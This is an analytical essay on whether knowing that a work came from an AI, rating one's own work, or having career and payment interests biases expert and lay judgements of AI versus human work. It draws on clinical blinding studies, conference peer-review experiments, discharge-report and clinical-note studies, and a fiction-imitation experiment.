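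Unblinded experts do not always favour human work. In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues (2026) compared physicians' discharge reports for 120 cases from a Spanish hospital with reports that GPT-4.1 generated from the same records. Ten primary care physicians from outside the hospital each scored both reports for 12 patients, and every report showed whether a physician or the AI had written it. The AI reports averaged 8.14 out of 10 and the physicians' reports 7.30.

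Seven of the ten raters scored the AI reports higher on average, by 0.42 to 2.92 points. The other three preferred the physicians' reports by 0.24 to 0.74 points. The AI did best on family history and on ranking the main diagnosis above the others. Physicians did better on allergies, where the AI often used a stock phrase that left unclear whether anyone had checked. Raters complained that the physicians' reports contained unexplained abbreviations and typing errors, and mixed Catalan with Spanish.

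These complaints suggest that at least part of the AI's lead reflected real quality, but the study's design cannot show how much. Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues warn that raters may have trusted the AI reports more because they knew a machine had produced them. The scores are equally compatible with the label having lowered the AI's ratings, in which case blinded raters would have given it a larger lead. Only one rater scored each case, so the study also cannot show whether a second physician would have agreed.

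Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues report that when other researchers had blinded raters compare AI and physician discharge summaries, the raters liked both about equally but found the AI's less complete and more prone to errors. The unblinded raters in Spain may have been more positive because the label biased them in favour of AI, because the AI tool was better, or because the hospital's own physicians wrote weaker reports.

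The raters' jobs may also have affected their ratings. Primary care physicians read hospital discharge reports but don't write them, so they had less reason than hospital doctors to defend the human versions. The people who chose to show the labels had a different interest, because the hospital and a technology company had developed the AI tool together. Both had staff among the paper's authors, who acknowledge that they could have hidden the labels.

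### Unblinded assessors in medical trials

Medical researchers have studied the effect of blinding for much longer. In a clinical trial, an assessor decides whether a wound has healed or how severe a patient's symptoms are. An assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may rate their outcomes more favorably. In some trials, blinded and unblinded assessors have rated the same patients, so their ratings can be compared directly.

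Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Each outcome was a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a fracture had healed. For each trial they calculated one odds ratio for treatment failure from the unblinded assessments and another from the blinded ones, then divided the first by the second:

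*ratio of odds ratios = unblinded odds ratio ÷ blinded odds ratio*

A value below 1 means unblinded assessors made the new treatment look better. The average was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96, so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average.

Very few biased judgements produced this difference. In the typical trial, changing the verdict on 3% of patients would have removed it. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and blinded assessors count 20 failures with the new treatment and 30 with the old one. The odds ratio is (20/80)/(30/70), or 0.58. If unblinded assessors count six of the 20 failures as successes, the odds ratio falls to (14/86)/(30/70), or 0.38. The ratio of the second odds ratio to the first is 0.65, although the assessors disagree about only six patients out of 200.

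The unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors among patients on the control treatment and 35% fewer among those on the new treatment. Most of the bias therefore came from overrating the favoured treatment, much as lay readers rated texts higher when they had a human label.

A second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), examined 16 trials in which assessors gave scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, which is closer to rating a report out of ten. Blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations. Unblinded assessors found a benefit 0.23 larger, an exaggeration of 68%, although the confidence interval for that percentage runs from 14% to 230%.

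A bias of fixed size distorts a comparison most when the true difference is small. A bias of 0.23 exaggerates a true difference of 0.8 by 29%, but it more than doubles a true difference of 0.2. In the opposite direction, the same bias would reverse a true lead of 0.2.

Agreement between raters offers little protection against bias. The trial with the largest bias compared two treatments for facial wrinkles, using a scale on which raters normally agree very well.

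In some of these trials, the blinded and unblinded assessors also used different procedures. In the wrinkle trial, the unblinded assessors were the doctors who had treated the patients, and they examined the patients in person, while the blinded assessors looked at photographs. Across the ten trials in the second review where the procedures differed, the average bias was 0.30 standard deviations. In the six where the procedure was the same, it was 0.09 and not statistically significant. The groups are too small to show that procedure explains the difference, but lack of blinding may account for less than the full 0.23.

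### Why a larger study found no average effect

In the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) instead compared trials that used blinding with other trials that did not. They found no evidence of an average difference in results, whether the people left unblinded were patients, healthcare providers or outcome assessors. Hróbjartsson co-wrote the study, so it did not come from a rival camp.

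Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues later reviewed both kinds of evidence in *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023). The table gives their figures for outcome assessors alongside the 2012 result. The estimate in the last row also adjusts for other differences between trials.

| Comparison | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Same trials, Hróbjartsson and colleagues | 21 | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) |
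| Same trials, three studies pooled by Pitre and colleagues | 83 | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) |
| Different trials, unadjusted | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) |
| Different trials, adjusted | 397 | 1.04 (0.88–1.22) |

The estimates disagree less than "36%" and "nothing" suggest. The larger pool of same-trial comparisons gives an exaggeration of 14%. The adjusted estimate from different trials is consistent with an exaggeration of up to 12%, or a bias of up to 22% in the other direction.

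The two methods can disagree mainly because trials differ in much more than blinding. A comparison within the same trial holds the patients and the treatment constant, but when comparing different trials, researchers have to separate the effect of blinding from everything else that distinguishes careful trials from careless ones. Hróbjartsson and colleagues mention a review of strength training in which 54 trials with unblinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in 19 trials with blinded assessors. Some of that gap may be assessor bias, but the unblinded trials may also have had other weaknesses or more effective training programmes.

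Such differences can also hide a bias. Researchers who can't blind their assessors might compensate by choosing outcomes that require less judgement. Their trials would then look no more biased than blinded ones, even though blinding would have mattered with a vaguer outcome. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that researchers have recorded. Unclear reporting can also hide a bias, because "double-blind" can refer to different people in different trials. If some trials are misclassified, the measured difference between blinded and unblinded trials shrinks.

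The type of outcome also matters. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016), a review of earlier research, gives a ratio of 1.01 for studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes. Knowing a patient's treatment can hardly change an assessor's judgment of whether the patient has died, so including deaths dilutes any bias. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) compared different trials and found no effect of unblinded assessors on reported side effects, even subjective ones.

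The same-trial evidence has its own selection problem. Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and most of those in the 2012 review tested surgery or other procedures. Assessors in those trials may have had stronger hopes for the new treatment than assessors in other trials.

The same-trial studies are more useful than MetaBLIND for judging whether knowing the source can change ratings of human and AI work. They keep the rated material constant, as an evaluator does by showing the same reports to one group with labels and another without. MetaBLIND helps more with whether readers can assume that any given unblinded result is inflated. Based on its findings, they can't, at least not by a standard amount. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding as a safeguard, because their result could reflect the limits of the method.

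Medical trials are an even weaker guide to the direction of the bias. Unblinded assessors usually favour the new treatment, but in one trial in the 2012 review, which compared a drug in tablet form with the intravenous version, they strongly favoured the older intravenous treatment. Some assessors may also overcorrect for a bias they expect in themselves. Experts who judge AI work could lean either way for similar reasons, as the psychiatrists and the Spanish physicians may have done.

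Some trial teams check for bias by having blinded assessors re-examine a small sample of patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against this, because a small sample can easily miss a bias large enough to change the result. The same problem arises when an evaluator collects hundreds of unblinded ratings and then repeats a few dozen of them blind. Similar results in the two sets are weak evidence that the labels did not bias the ratings.

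## Do experts rate their own work higher?

In some comparisons, experts judge AI work on a task they have done themselves. They may give their own version extra credit, but they also know the task unusually well, so a low grade for the AI can reflect bias, knowledge or both. Much of the evidence on how experts rate their own work comes from scientific peer review, where researchers have recorded authors' opinions of their own papers and other people's opinions of the same papers.

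### What authors expect

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, accepted 25.8% of the 9,034 papers it received in 2021. Just after that year's submission deadline, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked authors to estimate the chance that each of their papers would be accepted (*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, 2022). The median estimate was 70%, although the question included the conference's acceptance rate over the previous four years, which was about 21%.

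Authors who estimated a paper's chance of acceptance at 35% or less were about right. Above 35%, papers with higher estimates were not accepted more often. The response rate was only 26.7%, but about 27% of the answers concerned papers that were later accepted, so the respondents' papers were no stronger than the rest.

Experienced authors were also too optimistic. Rastogi and colleagues scored each estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance by its squared distance from the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so a lower score is better. Senior authors whom the conference had invited to oversee other reviewers averaged 0.33. If a quarter of papers are accepted, someone who answers 25% every time averages 0.19.

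However, an author can overestimate a paper's chances by misjudging the reviewers rather than the paper. The organisers sent 10% of the 2021 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Some authors may also have exaggerated in case a reviewer saw their answers, although the survey promised that none would. A much smaller survey by Gardner and colleagues, described by Rastogi and colleagues, measures the own-work effect more directly because it asked authors to rate their papers. Sixty authors at an engineering education conference responded over two years, and 75% rated their own paper above the reviewers' average.

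### What authors know

Authors do much better when they compare their own papers with one another. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked authors who had submitted several papers to another large AI conference to rank them by quality. They collected 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers. Reviewers gave the authors' top choices an average of 4.80 out of 10 and their bottom choices 4.50, a small gap but far too consistent to be due to chance.

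These authors also had a fair idea of how unpredictable reviewing is. On average, they estimated a 36.6% chance that their lowest-ranked paper would score at least as well as their highest-ranked one, and this happened to 42.2% of them. They were slightly overconfident, but far less than the threefold overestimate at NeurIPS.

Both results make sense if authors overrate all their own work by a similar amount. An author who rates each of their own papers a point too high still ranks them correctly. When an expert compares their own work with AI work, only the expert's piece gets the extra point, which can change the result.

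Su and colleagues used the rankings to adjust the reviewers' scores. Suppose an author's four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks the third paper above the second. The method replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, 5.5, which is the smallest change that removes the contradiction. The researchers adjusted one randomly chosen review score per paper and checked the result against the average of the paper's other reviews. The adjustment cut the squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings. Some of this gain may come from averaging noisy scores, which can help even when a ranking contains no information.

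Citations provide a test that doesn't depend on reviewers. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, counted citations to 1,527 of the ranked papers over 16 months. Among accepted papers, the authors' top choices averaged 27.4 citations and their bottom choices 13.8. Splitting the same authors' papers by reviewers' final scores gave a smaller gap, 25.6 against 17.6, which was not statistically significant. The most-cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice, but reviewers had scored it below the authors' other submissions. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for self-citations and for how early a paper appeared online. Authors may still have promoted their favourites in other ways, such as in talks.

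When two NeurIPS co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed 32% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues see this as a reason not to treat an author's ranking as a gold standard. Still, co-authors would agree 68% of the time if each picked the better paper 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Co-authors who talk to each other probably share some mistakes, which would mean they pick the better paper less than 80% of the time.

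### Grading an AI on the same question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a *shadow evaluation*, in which researchers grade an AI's attempt at their own research question. The study used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public. An AI agent worked on each paper's central question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors graded the result as conference reviewers would, knowing that an AI had written it.

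One question was whether changing a language model's internal weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data, lose accuracy because the data have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the TabPFN paper 1, a "strong reject".

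Kirgis and colleagues deliberately had unblinded authors judge the agent's work. Reviewers at AI conferences often lack expertise in a paper's exact topic and have only a few hours to review it. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted. The original authors had spent months on the same question and could judge in detail whether the agent had made progress. The arrangement also resembles what many forecasts of automated research describe, where scientists hand whole projects to AI agents and decide whether the results are useful.

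The researchers acknowledge that the graders knew the papers came from an AI and might have preferred their own approach. The graders were also co-authors of the study, and one belonged to the core team. The researchers disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and warn that this view could have affected the study's design and the reading of the agents' logs.

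The original authors did not grade their own papers, so they had no human score to inflate. But they could still have judged the agent's work against their own. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, wrote in a side comment meant to stay out of the formal review that it "basically misses the point of our paper". The agent's instructions never mentioned the "unsupervised search" that was part of that point.

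Other objections are valid regardless of who makes them. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen also pointed out that the agent's own detector scored 0.76 on synthetic data but only 0.60 on real data, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which is enough for rejection without review.

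Nguyen's familiarity with the question could have raised or lowered Nguyen's opinion of the agent's result. Nguyen knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, and so could confirm a result that another reviewer might have doubted. But the same familiarity can make a correct result seem unoriginal.

AI reviewers that saw only the finished papers were milder. The agents' built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the authors' objections, but it mostly settled on "weak reject". One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the built-in reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything, because they had only two papers and both were bad.

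The two papers would have deserved a borderline acceptance, a 4, only if the graders' bias had lowered one grade by two points and the other by three. The label effects in the earlier sections are all much smaller than that, so the rejections are probably right. But a bias of half a point or a point could well have affected the exact grades.

### Can outsiders check the grades?

Kirgis and colleagues released the full expert reviews and invited other specialists to judge the agents' work. But they withheld the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs because the human paper on that question was not yet public when they published in August 2026. Outsiders can therefore re-grade the paper that scored 2, but they have little beyond the review for the TabPFN paper, which scored 1. The researchers also repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. This makes it less likely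 that one model or its software caused the result, but it does not test the graders.

No one appears to have published a blinded re-grading of either paper. A specialist who downloads the released paper knows that an AI wrote it, so a blinded test would need reviewers who have not heard of the study. The human version of the personality paper is now public, so those reviewers could grade it alongside the AI version.

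Kirgis and colleagues mention a similar project in the natural sciences by Ahmed and colleagues, in which experts compared AI-written papers with originals they had not written themselves. This removes the own-work effect. However, the originals were already published, so it is harder to rule out that an AI had seen the answer.

### Doctors and their own reports

A hospital study by Tie, Shin and colleagues (2023), *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, comes closest to measuring whether experts rate their own work higher in a comparison that also includes AI work. Physicians end a PET scan report with an "impression" that sums up the findings. Three physicians each reviewed the impressions from 12 of their own past reports and 12 by colleagues, along with impressions a language model wrote for the same cases. They scored each impression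 by how much they would change before using it, with 5 meaning no changes.

The physicians rated their own impressions 4.75 on average and their colleagues' 4.03. The model imitated each physician's personal style when writing impressions for that physician's cases, and these scored 4.08. The model therefore scored 0.67 points below the physicians' own texts but roughly tied with their colleagues'.

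The 0.72-point gap between the physicians' own texts and their colleagues' does not isolate the own-work effect, because the two sets came from different patients and a physician naturally changes less in a text that already follows their own habits. The detailed scores suggest that style mattered a lot. The physicians marked their colleagues down mainly for clarity and organisation (2.50 out of 3, against 2.92 for their own texts), and the model mainly for factual errors and poor recommendations. The model was small and is long outdated, so its errors don't show how well current AI performs.

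The researchers withheld the name of the physician who had dictated each report. This probably did not blind the raters well, because the physicians' styles were distinct enough for a model to learn. The physicians' comments also refer to the "AI impression", so they seem to have known which texts the model had written.

In a Danish study, by contrast, doctors rated their own clinical notes lower than outsiders did. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice*, Olsen, Harbig and colleagues (2026) followed 20 general practitioners before and after they started using a tool that drafts notes from the conversation with the patient. The doctors edited and approved each draft, then rated the final note. Two outside physicians rated the same 475 notes on the same five-point scales without knowing which the tool had helped to write.

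| | Doctors, before AI | Outsiders, before AI | Doctors, with AI | Outsiders, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 4.02 | 4.29 | 4.05 | 4.53 |
| Structure | 3.99 | 4.30 | 4.45 | 4.60 |
| Clarity | 4.10 | 4.42 | 4.42 | 4.73 |

The doctors rated their own notes lower than the outsiders did on every measure, both before and after the change. They may have been modest, but they had also just seen the patient and knew what a note left out, whereas the outsiders had only the note. The outsiders may also have been lenient raters. If Olsen and colleagues had asked the doctors to rate some of each other's notes too, they could have checked whether the doctors were harsh on all notes or only on their own.

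The result also depends heavily on the outside rater. One gave the notes from before the tool arrived 4.00 for quality, almost exactly the doctors' own figure, and the other gave them 4.58. With AI, the first rater's quality score rose to 4.63, while the second's fell to 4.44. Agreement between the two was low on every scale.

Every note in the study was partly or wholly the doctor's own, so the study does not show whether doctors favour their own work over an AI's. But it is evidence that experts do not always rate their own work higher. A professional rating a routine note minutes after writing it may feel differently about it than a researcher does about a paper that took months.

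### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have had the same experts judge their own work against AI work both blind and unblinded. The own-work effect in AI comparisons is therefore only an inference from peer review and clinical reports. The PET study supports this inference, but the Danish study shows that the effect can't be assumed.

One reason for the gap in evidence is that experts usually recognise their own work, so a blind condition is hard to create. Another is that careful evaluators don't let experts rate their own work. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians never rated summaries they had written, and the writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study never judged their own excerpts. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves the size of the effect unknown.

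Researchers could measure it without blinding anyone to authorship. An author and an equally skilled colleague would each rate the author's work and the AI's, with true labels showing:

*own-work effect = author's human-minus-AI gap − colleague's human-minus-AI gap*

Subtracting one gap from the other removes the difference in quality and the average label effect. A single pair of raters would not be enough, because the author might dislike AI more than the colleague does. If everyone served as both author and colleague, such differences would largely cancel out.

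## Do pay and career interests affect verdicts on AI?

Evaluators can stop experts from judging their own work, but they can't easily remove a professional stake, because the people best able to judge a piece of work usually earn a living from that kind of work.

### Four interests

A career is only one of the interests a rater may bring to a comparison, and the same interest can pull in different directions.

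| Interest | Usual effect on ratings | Possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the occupation | Favours human work, because a win for AI could reduce fees and demand | Favours AI, if evidence of a threat would help the profession win legal protection |
| Protecting one's standing as an expert | Favours work that seems human, because choosing the AI's could look like poor judgement | Favours AI, if the rater wants to seem open-minded |
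| Earning the rating fee | Favours neither side, but rewards speed | Favours the expected majority verdict, if a bonus depends on agreement |
| Pleasing whoever commissioned the study | Favours the result the rater thinks they want | Favours the opposite, if the rater distrusts them |

Raters can skew a blind comparison to protect their jobs or reputations only if they guess which work is the AI's. Their fee can distort the result even when they can't guess, if it encourages them to hurry. Hurried raters rely on what they can see at a glance, such as fluent sentences and a tidy layout, which favors whichever side is better at those.

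### Twenty-eight writers judge AI

The main test of whether career interests affect verdicts comes from two papers about the same 28 writers, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* and the larger study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. All but one had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts, mostly at leading US programmes, and several have since signed contracts with major publishers. They were at the start of careers that AI could damage. For $75 each, they wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, then judged one another's excerpts blind against AI versions.

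GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote some of the AI versions, using the same instructions and sample excerpts as the writers. For 30 of the 50 authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the author's complete works. These models are long out of date, but that matters little here because the question is about the judges.

Three of the writers judged each pair, as did five lay readers, and the majority decided. Judges had to choose one text, so there were no ties. The table gives the share of pairs in which the majority preferred the AI's text.

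| Judges and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Lay readers, writing quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay readers, closeness to the author's style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

When the models were only prompted, the experts preferred the quality of the human text in 82.7% of pairs, but they favoured the AI text after fine-tuning. Lay readers leaned towards the AI text in both cases.

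Majority voting exaggerates how strongly the experts preferred one side. When each expert's vote is counted separately, the human text won about 73% of votes against prompted AI, and the AI won 58% after fine-tuning. The reversal still holds for GPT-4o, the only model in both conditions, whose share of expert votes on quality rose from 19% when prompted to 58% when fine-tuned.

No judge rated their own excerpt, but three writers imitated each author. A judge could therefore have written their own version of a passage, then measured the AI's version and a colleague's against it. Some writers came from the same few programmes and might have recognised a classmate's prose, although that is harder when everyone is imitating another author.

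### Self-interest, taste or recognition?

There are three plausible reasons why the experts rejected the prompted AI text when lay readers did not.

| Explanation | Why experts rejected prompted AI | Why fine-tuning changed their verdict | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | They recognised it and wanted writers to win | They no longer knew which text to vote against | Equally skilled readers with no career at risk would be kinder to recognisable AI text |
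| Better taste | It had faults that lay readers missed or didn't mind | Most of the faults had gone | Experts would object to the same faults in human writing |
| Recognition of AI style | They recognised it and disliked it for being AI | They no longer recognised it | Other readers who can spot AI text would also reject it, even with nothing to lose |

The reversal after fine-tuning doesn't rule out self-interest, even though the writers had as much to lose as before. Fine-tuning both improved the writing and hid its source, so all three explanations predict the reversal. The result does show that these experts were willing to choose AI writing when they didn't know its source. Law professors also preferred AI work to their peers' in another blinded comparison.

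Judging a passage's quality can be hard to separate from recognising it as AI writing. Three experts compared a writer's imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte with one GPT-4o produced from a prompt, and all three chose the human one. Two of them objected to the AI's comparison of the passing weeks to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle". When the same human excerpt faced the fine-tuned version, all three experts chose the AI. The simile is in the text, so the complaint isn't just an excuse, but an odd simile can also make a reader suspect AI.

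The differences between models suggest that taste played some part. Experts chose Claude's prompted text in 43% of votes on quality, but GPT-4o's and Gemini's in only 19% each. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted texts, so it must have caught at least about 45 of Claude's 50. If the experts had recognised AI text as reliably as Pangram and simply voted against it, Claude should have done as badly as the others. But Claude's text may have been harder for people to recognise than for software.

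The gap between experts and lay readers also suggests that taste affects verdicts. Chakrabarty and colleagues had 516 college-educated lay readers judge the same pairs. On quality, lay readers gave prompted AI about 57% of their votes, 30 points more than the experts did. They gave fine-tuned AI 70%, 12 points more than the experts. Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned texts, so the gap should have almost disappeared after fine-tuning if it came entirely from experts recognizing AI writing. The remaining 12 points probably reflect different standards, unless the experts noticed signs that the software missed.

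### What the detectability analysis can show

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether readers were less likely to choose texts that scored higher on Pangram, an AI detector. In the prompted condition, the odds that experts chose a text for quality were 87% lower at the highest detection score than at the lowest (odds ratio 0.13). Lay readers showed no such penalty, and fine-tuning removed most of it among experts.

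This result can't show whether experts preferred the human texts because the AI texts were recognisable or because they were worse. Pangram gave nearly all the human texts a score close to 0 and nearly all the prompted AI texts a score close to 1, so the detection score carried almost the same information as the true source. The experts' odds ratio for AI against human text was also 0.13. The analysis therefore largely repeats the finding that experts preferred the human texts.

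A similar problem arises after fine-tuning. Three percent of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts is about one text, so the experts had hardly any detectable fine-tuned writing to react to. The model estimates that they would choose such a text 68% of the time, but the confidence interval runs from 37% to 89%.

The researchers then estimated how much of the detection penalty measurable features of the writing could explain. Among the experts, clichés accounted for 16.4% of it, and all three features tested accounted for 25.4% together. Other faults may explain some of the rest. In an interview for the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), co-author Paramveer Dhillon said the experts also disliked over-explained emotions and unearned smoothness. Even the 16.4% doesn't clearly reflect taste, because clichés can also reveal that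 AI wrote the text.

A better test would separate experts' taste from their recognition of AI text. Researchers could ask experts to judge polished AI text that still sounds like AI, along with human text containing the same clichés. If the experts marked down the clichés equally in both, that would suggest their verdicts reflect taste. If they marked down the polished text only when they thought it was AI, that would suggest recognition or self-interest.

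### What the writers said afterwards

Interviews with 21 of the writers a few weeks after the judging leave little doubt that they had a stake in the outcome. Almost all were worried about AI's ability to imitate sophisticated literary voices, and one called it a threat to making a living from writing.

The writers also cared about their standing as experts. One said, "You want to always be picking the person," and was more disappointed about choosing AI texts than about other judges doing so. Another had expected to be better at telling AI writing from human writing and was "pretty horrified". These reactions suggest that the writers had not recognised the AI texts they chose, and that some would have been reluctant to choose them if they had.

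The interviews provide much less evidence about the texts the writers rejected. Before each interview, the researchers sent the writer 15 pairs, all of which the AI had won. In ten, another judge had preferred the AI's excerpt to the writer's own, and in five, the writer had preferred the AI's excerpt to a colleague's. Self-interest would have affected verdicts in the other pairs, where a writer may have recognised the AI's text and voted against it.

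After learning what they had chosen, several writers revised their idea of good writing, putting more weight on the human process and intention behind a text and less on its polish. One wondered whether they had looked mainly for readability and passed over something more original. That doubt may be fair for a short excerpt, but a rater who knows the source from the start could use the same reasoning to pick whichever standard favours the human.

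Chakrabarty and colleagues can't show how often that would happen, because none of their judges saw the true labels. Researchers could find out by showing true labels both to working writers and to people with similar training but no career to protect, such as retired editors. The stake effect would be how much more the labels moved the working writers towards the human text than they moved the other group.

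### How payment shapes effort and honesty

The experts received $75 for judging ten pairs on quality and $100 for judging ten on style, whichever texts they chose. The fee gave them no reason to prefer the human or the AI texts, but it rewarded speed. A judge who spent 15 minutes on each quality comparison would earn $30 an hour, and one who spent five minutes would earn $90.

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between raters, warns that flat fees favour speed over accuracy and leave careful raters with low hourly pay. Tight deadlines have a similar effect, and can make raters agree only because they rely on the same superficial cues. The guide recommends an hourly rate based on how long the work actually takes. This removes the financial incentive to rush, but doesn't ensure that raters pay attention.

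Chakrabarty and colleagues kept the flat fee for experts but checked for careless work. Judges had to explain each choice with evidence from the text, and the researchers excluded participants who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations. These checks catch raters who don't read, but are less likely to catch a careful rater who wants one side to win, because that rater can still write a good explanation.

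A bonus for accuracy gives raters a reason to take care, but it may not help much. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), people who labelled images were right 85.6% of the time with clear rules and 76.8% with incomplete ones. An accuracy bonus added only about two percentage points overall. It made no significant difference when the rules were incomplete, presumably because raters didn't know what counted as a correct answer.

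Quality comparisons also often have no correct answer to reward, but raters can be rewarded for consistency instead. In *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), participants making subjective judgements could earn up to a dollar extra for giving the same answers when trials were repeated. This discourages random clicking but not bias, since a rater who chose the human text every time would collect the full bonus.

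Agreement with other raters is another substitute. *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016) describes an experiment in which crowdworkers labelled the emotions in ten tweets for 50 cents and could earn a 10-cent bonus. The researchers randomly varied how they described the bonus, and one version tied it to agreement with peers.

Paying raters a bonus for matching the majority can reward dishonest votes. Suppose a translator thinks the AI's version is better but expects a 70% chance that most colleagues will choose the human one. If the bonus is $10, an honest vote earns $3 on average and a vote for the human version earns $7. The bonus can therefore lead raters who don't share a bias to vote as if they did, and the evaluator may mistake their agreement for reliability.

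Raters may also care about getting future work. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited lay readers only if researchers on the recruitment platform had accepted all their previous work. This screens out careless people, but a single rejection could also shut a reader out of similar studies. Readers therefore have a reason to give the answers they think the researchers want, even if their current fee is fixed.

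### Ratings that decide a prize

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, studied what happens when raters can gain money from their own scores. They held an online art competition where members of the public made images with the AI model DALL-E 3. The ten highest-rated of 264 images won $25 each. Some entrants judged only their own images, others also judged other people's, and a third group judged without entering.

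Entrants in the first group scored their own images 1.99 points out of ten higher than non-entrants did. Entrants who judged both their own and other people's images scored their own 1.57 points higher.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* cites the study by Lima and colleagues as evidence that people rate their own AI creations higher, especially when money is at stake. The study's evidence about money is weaker than its evidence about authorship, because every entrant was competing for a prize and no group rated its own images with nothing to win. The researchers instead compared the score that decided the prize with ratings of creativity, effort and skill, which did not affect the prize.

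Because the questions used different scales, the fairest comparison is the extra credit as a share of each scale's range. Among entrants who judged both kinds of image, it was 16% for the prize-deciding score, 8% for effort and 5% for creativity. But when the first group's ratings are compared with those of people who had not entered, the figures are much closer together, at 20%, 13% and 15%. Entrants may also have found it easier to call their image good than to claim that typing a prompt had taken great effort.

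Entrants did not mark down their rivals, and scored other people's images 0.24 points higher than non-entrants did, a difference that could be due to chance. This is the more relevant finding for professional comparisons, where experts who don't judge their own work can help their side only by favouring a colleague or marking down the AI.

However, this is not strong evidence that professionals would be fair. Each entrant who judged rivals saw only four of their images, so giving low scores would have done little to improve the entrant's own chances. The rivals were also people using the same tool, not a technology that threatened the entrant's job. But one vote in a study does little to protect a profession either, so professionals may have less reason to vote strategically than their worries about AI suggest.

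### What the commissioner wants

The organisation behind a comparison may have a stronger interest in the result than any of the raters do. An AI developer usually benefits when its model does well, but might prefer a low score on a dangerous skill if a high one would lead to restrictions. Companies that sell expert-made data to developers benefit if AI still falls short of experts, because that keeps their product in demand. A professional body may want its members to outperform AI or, if it is campaigning for legal protection, may want AI to look like a serious threat.

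Whoever commissions a comparison can influence the result even if the raters are unbiased, because they choose the tasks, the people who supply the human baseline, and often which findings to publish. In OpenAI's GDPval test, the strongest model came from Anthropic, a rival, which is evidence against favouritism towards OpenAI's own products. But both companies benefit if AI in general looks capable of professional work, and the ranking is little help in judging whether that shared interest affected the test.

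Researchers without a product to sell can also have a stake in the results. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, use their results to argue that training a model on an author's books to imitate that author should not count as fair use under US law. Courts deciding fair use consider harm to the market for the original work, so this argument for protecting writers is stronger if readers like the AI imitations.

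The researchers filed their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and released their data, which makes it hard to adjust the analysis to suit an argument. These safeguards don't settle whether the human baseline was fair. The study compared the AI's writing with imitations by early-career writers, not with the famous authors' own prose. The researchers left out the originals because judges might have read them or found them online, but the originals could have been much harder to beat.

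Pay can affect the human writing being judged as well as the judges. The writers could spend as long as they liked on each excerpt but earned a flat $75 for it. One said in an interview that they had seen the task partly as work done for the money. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* acknowledges that it is unclear whether payment improved the writing, because the best creative work usually depends on other motives. If the writers held back, the AI's win after fine-tuning overstates how well it would compare with their best work, even if every judge was impartial.

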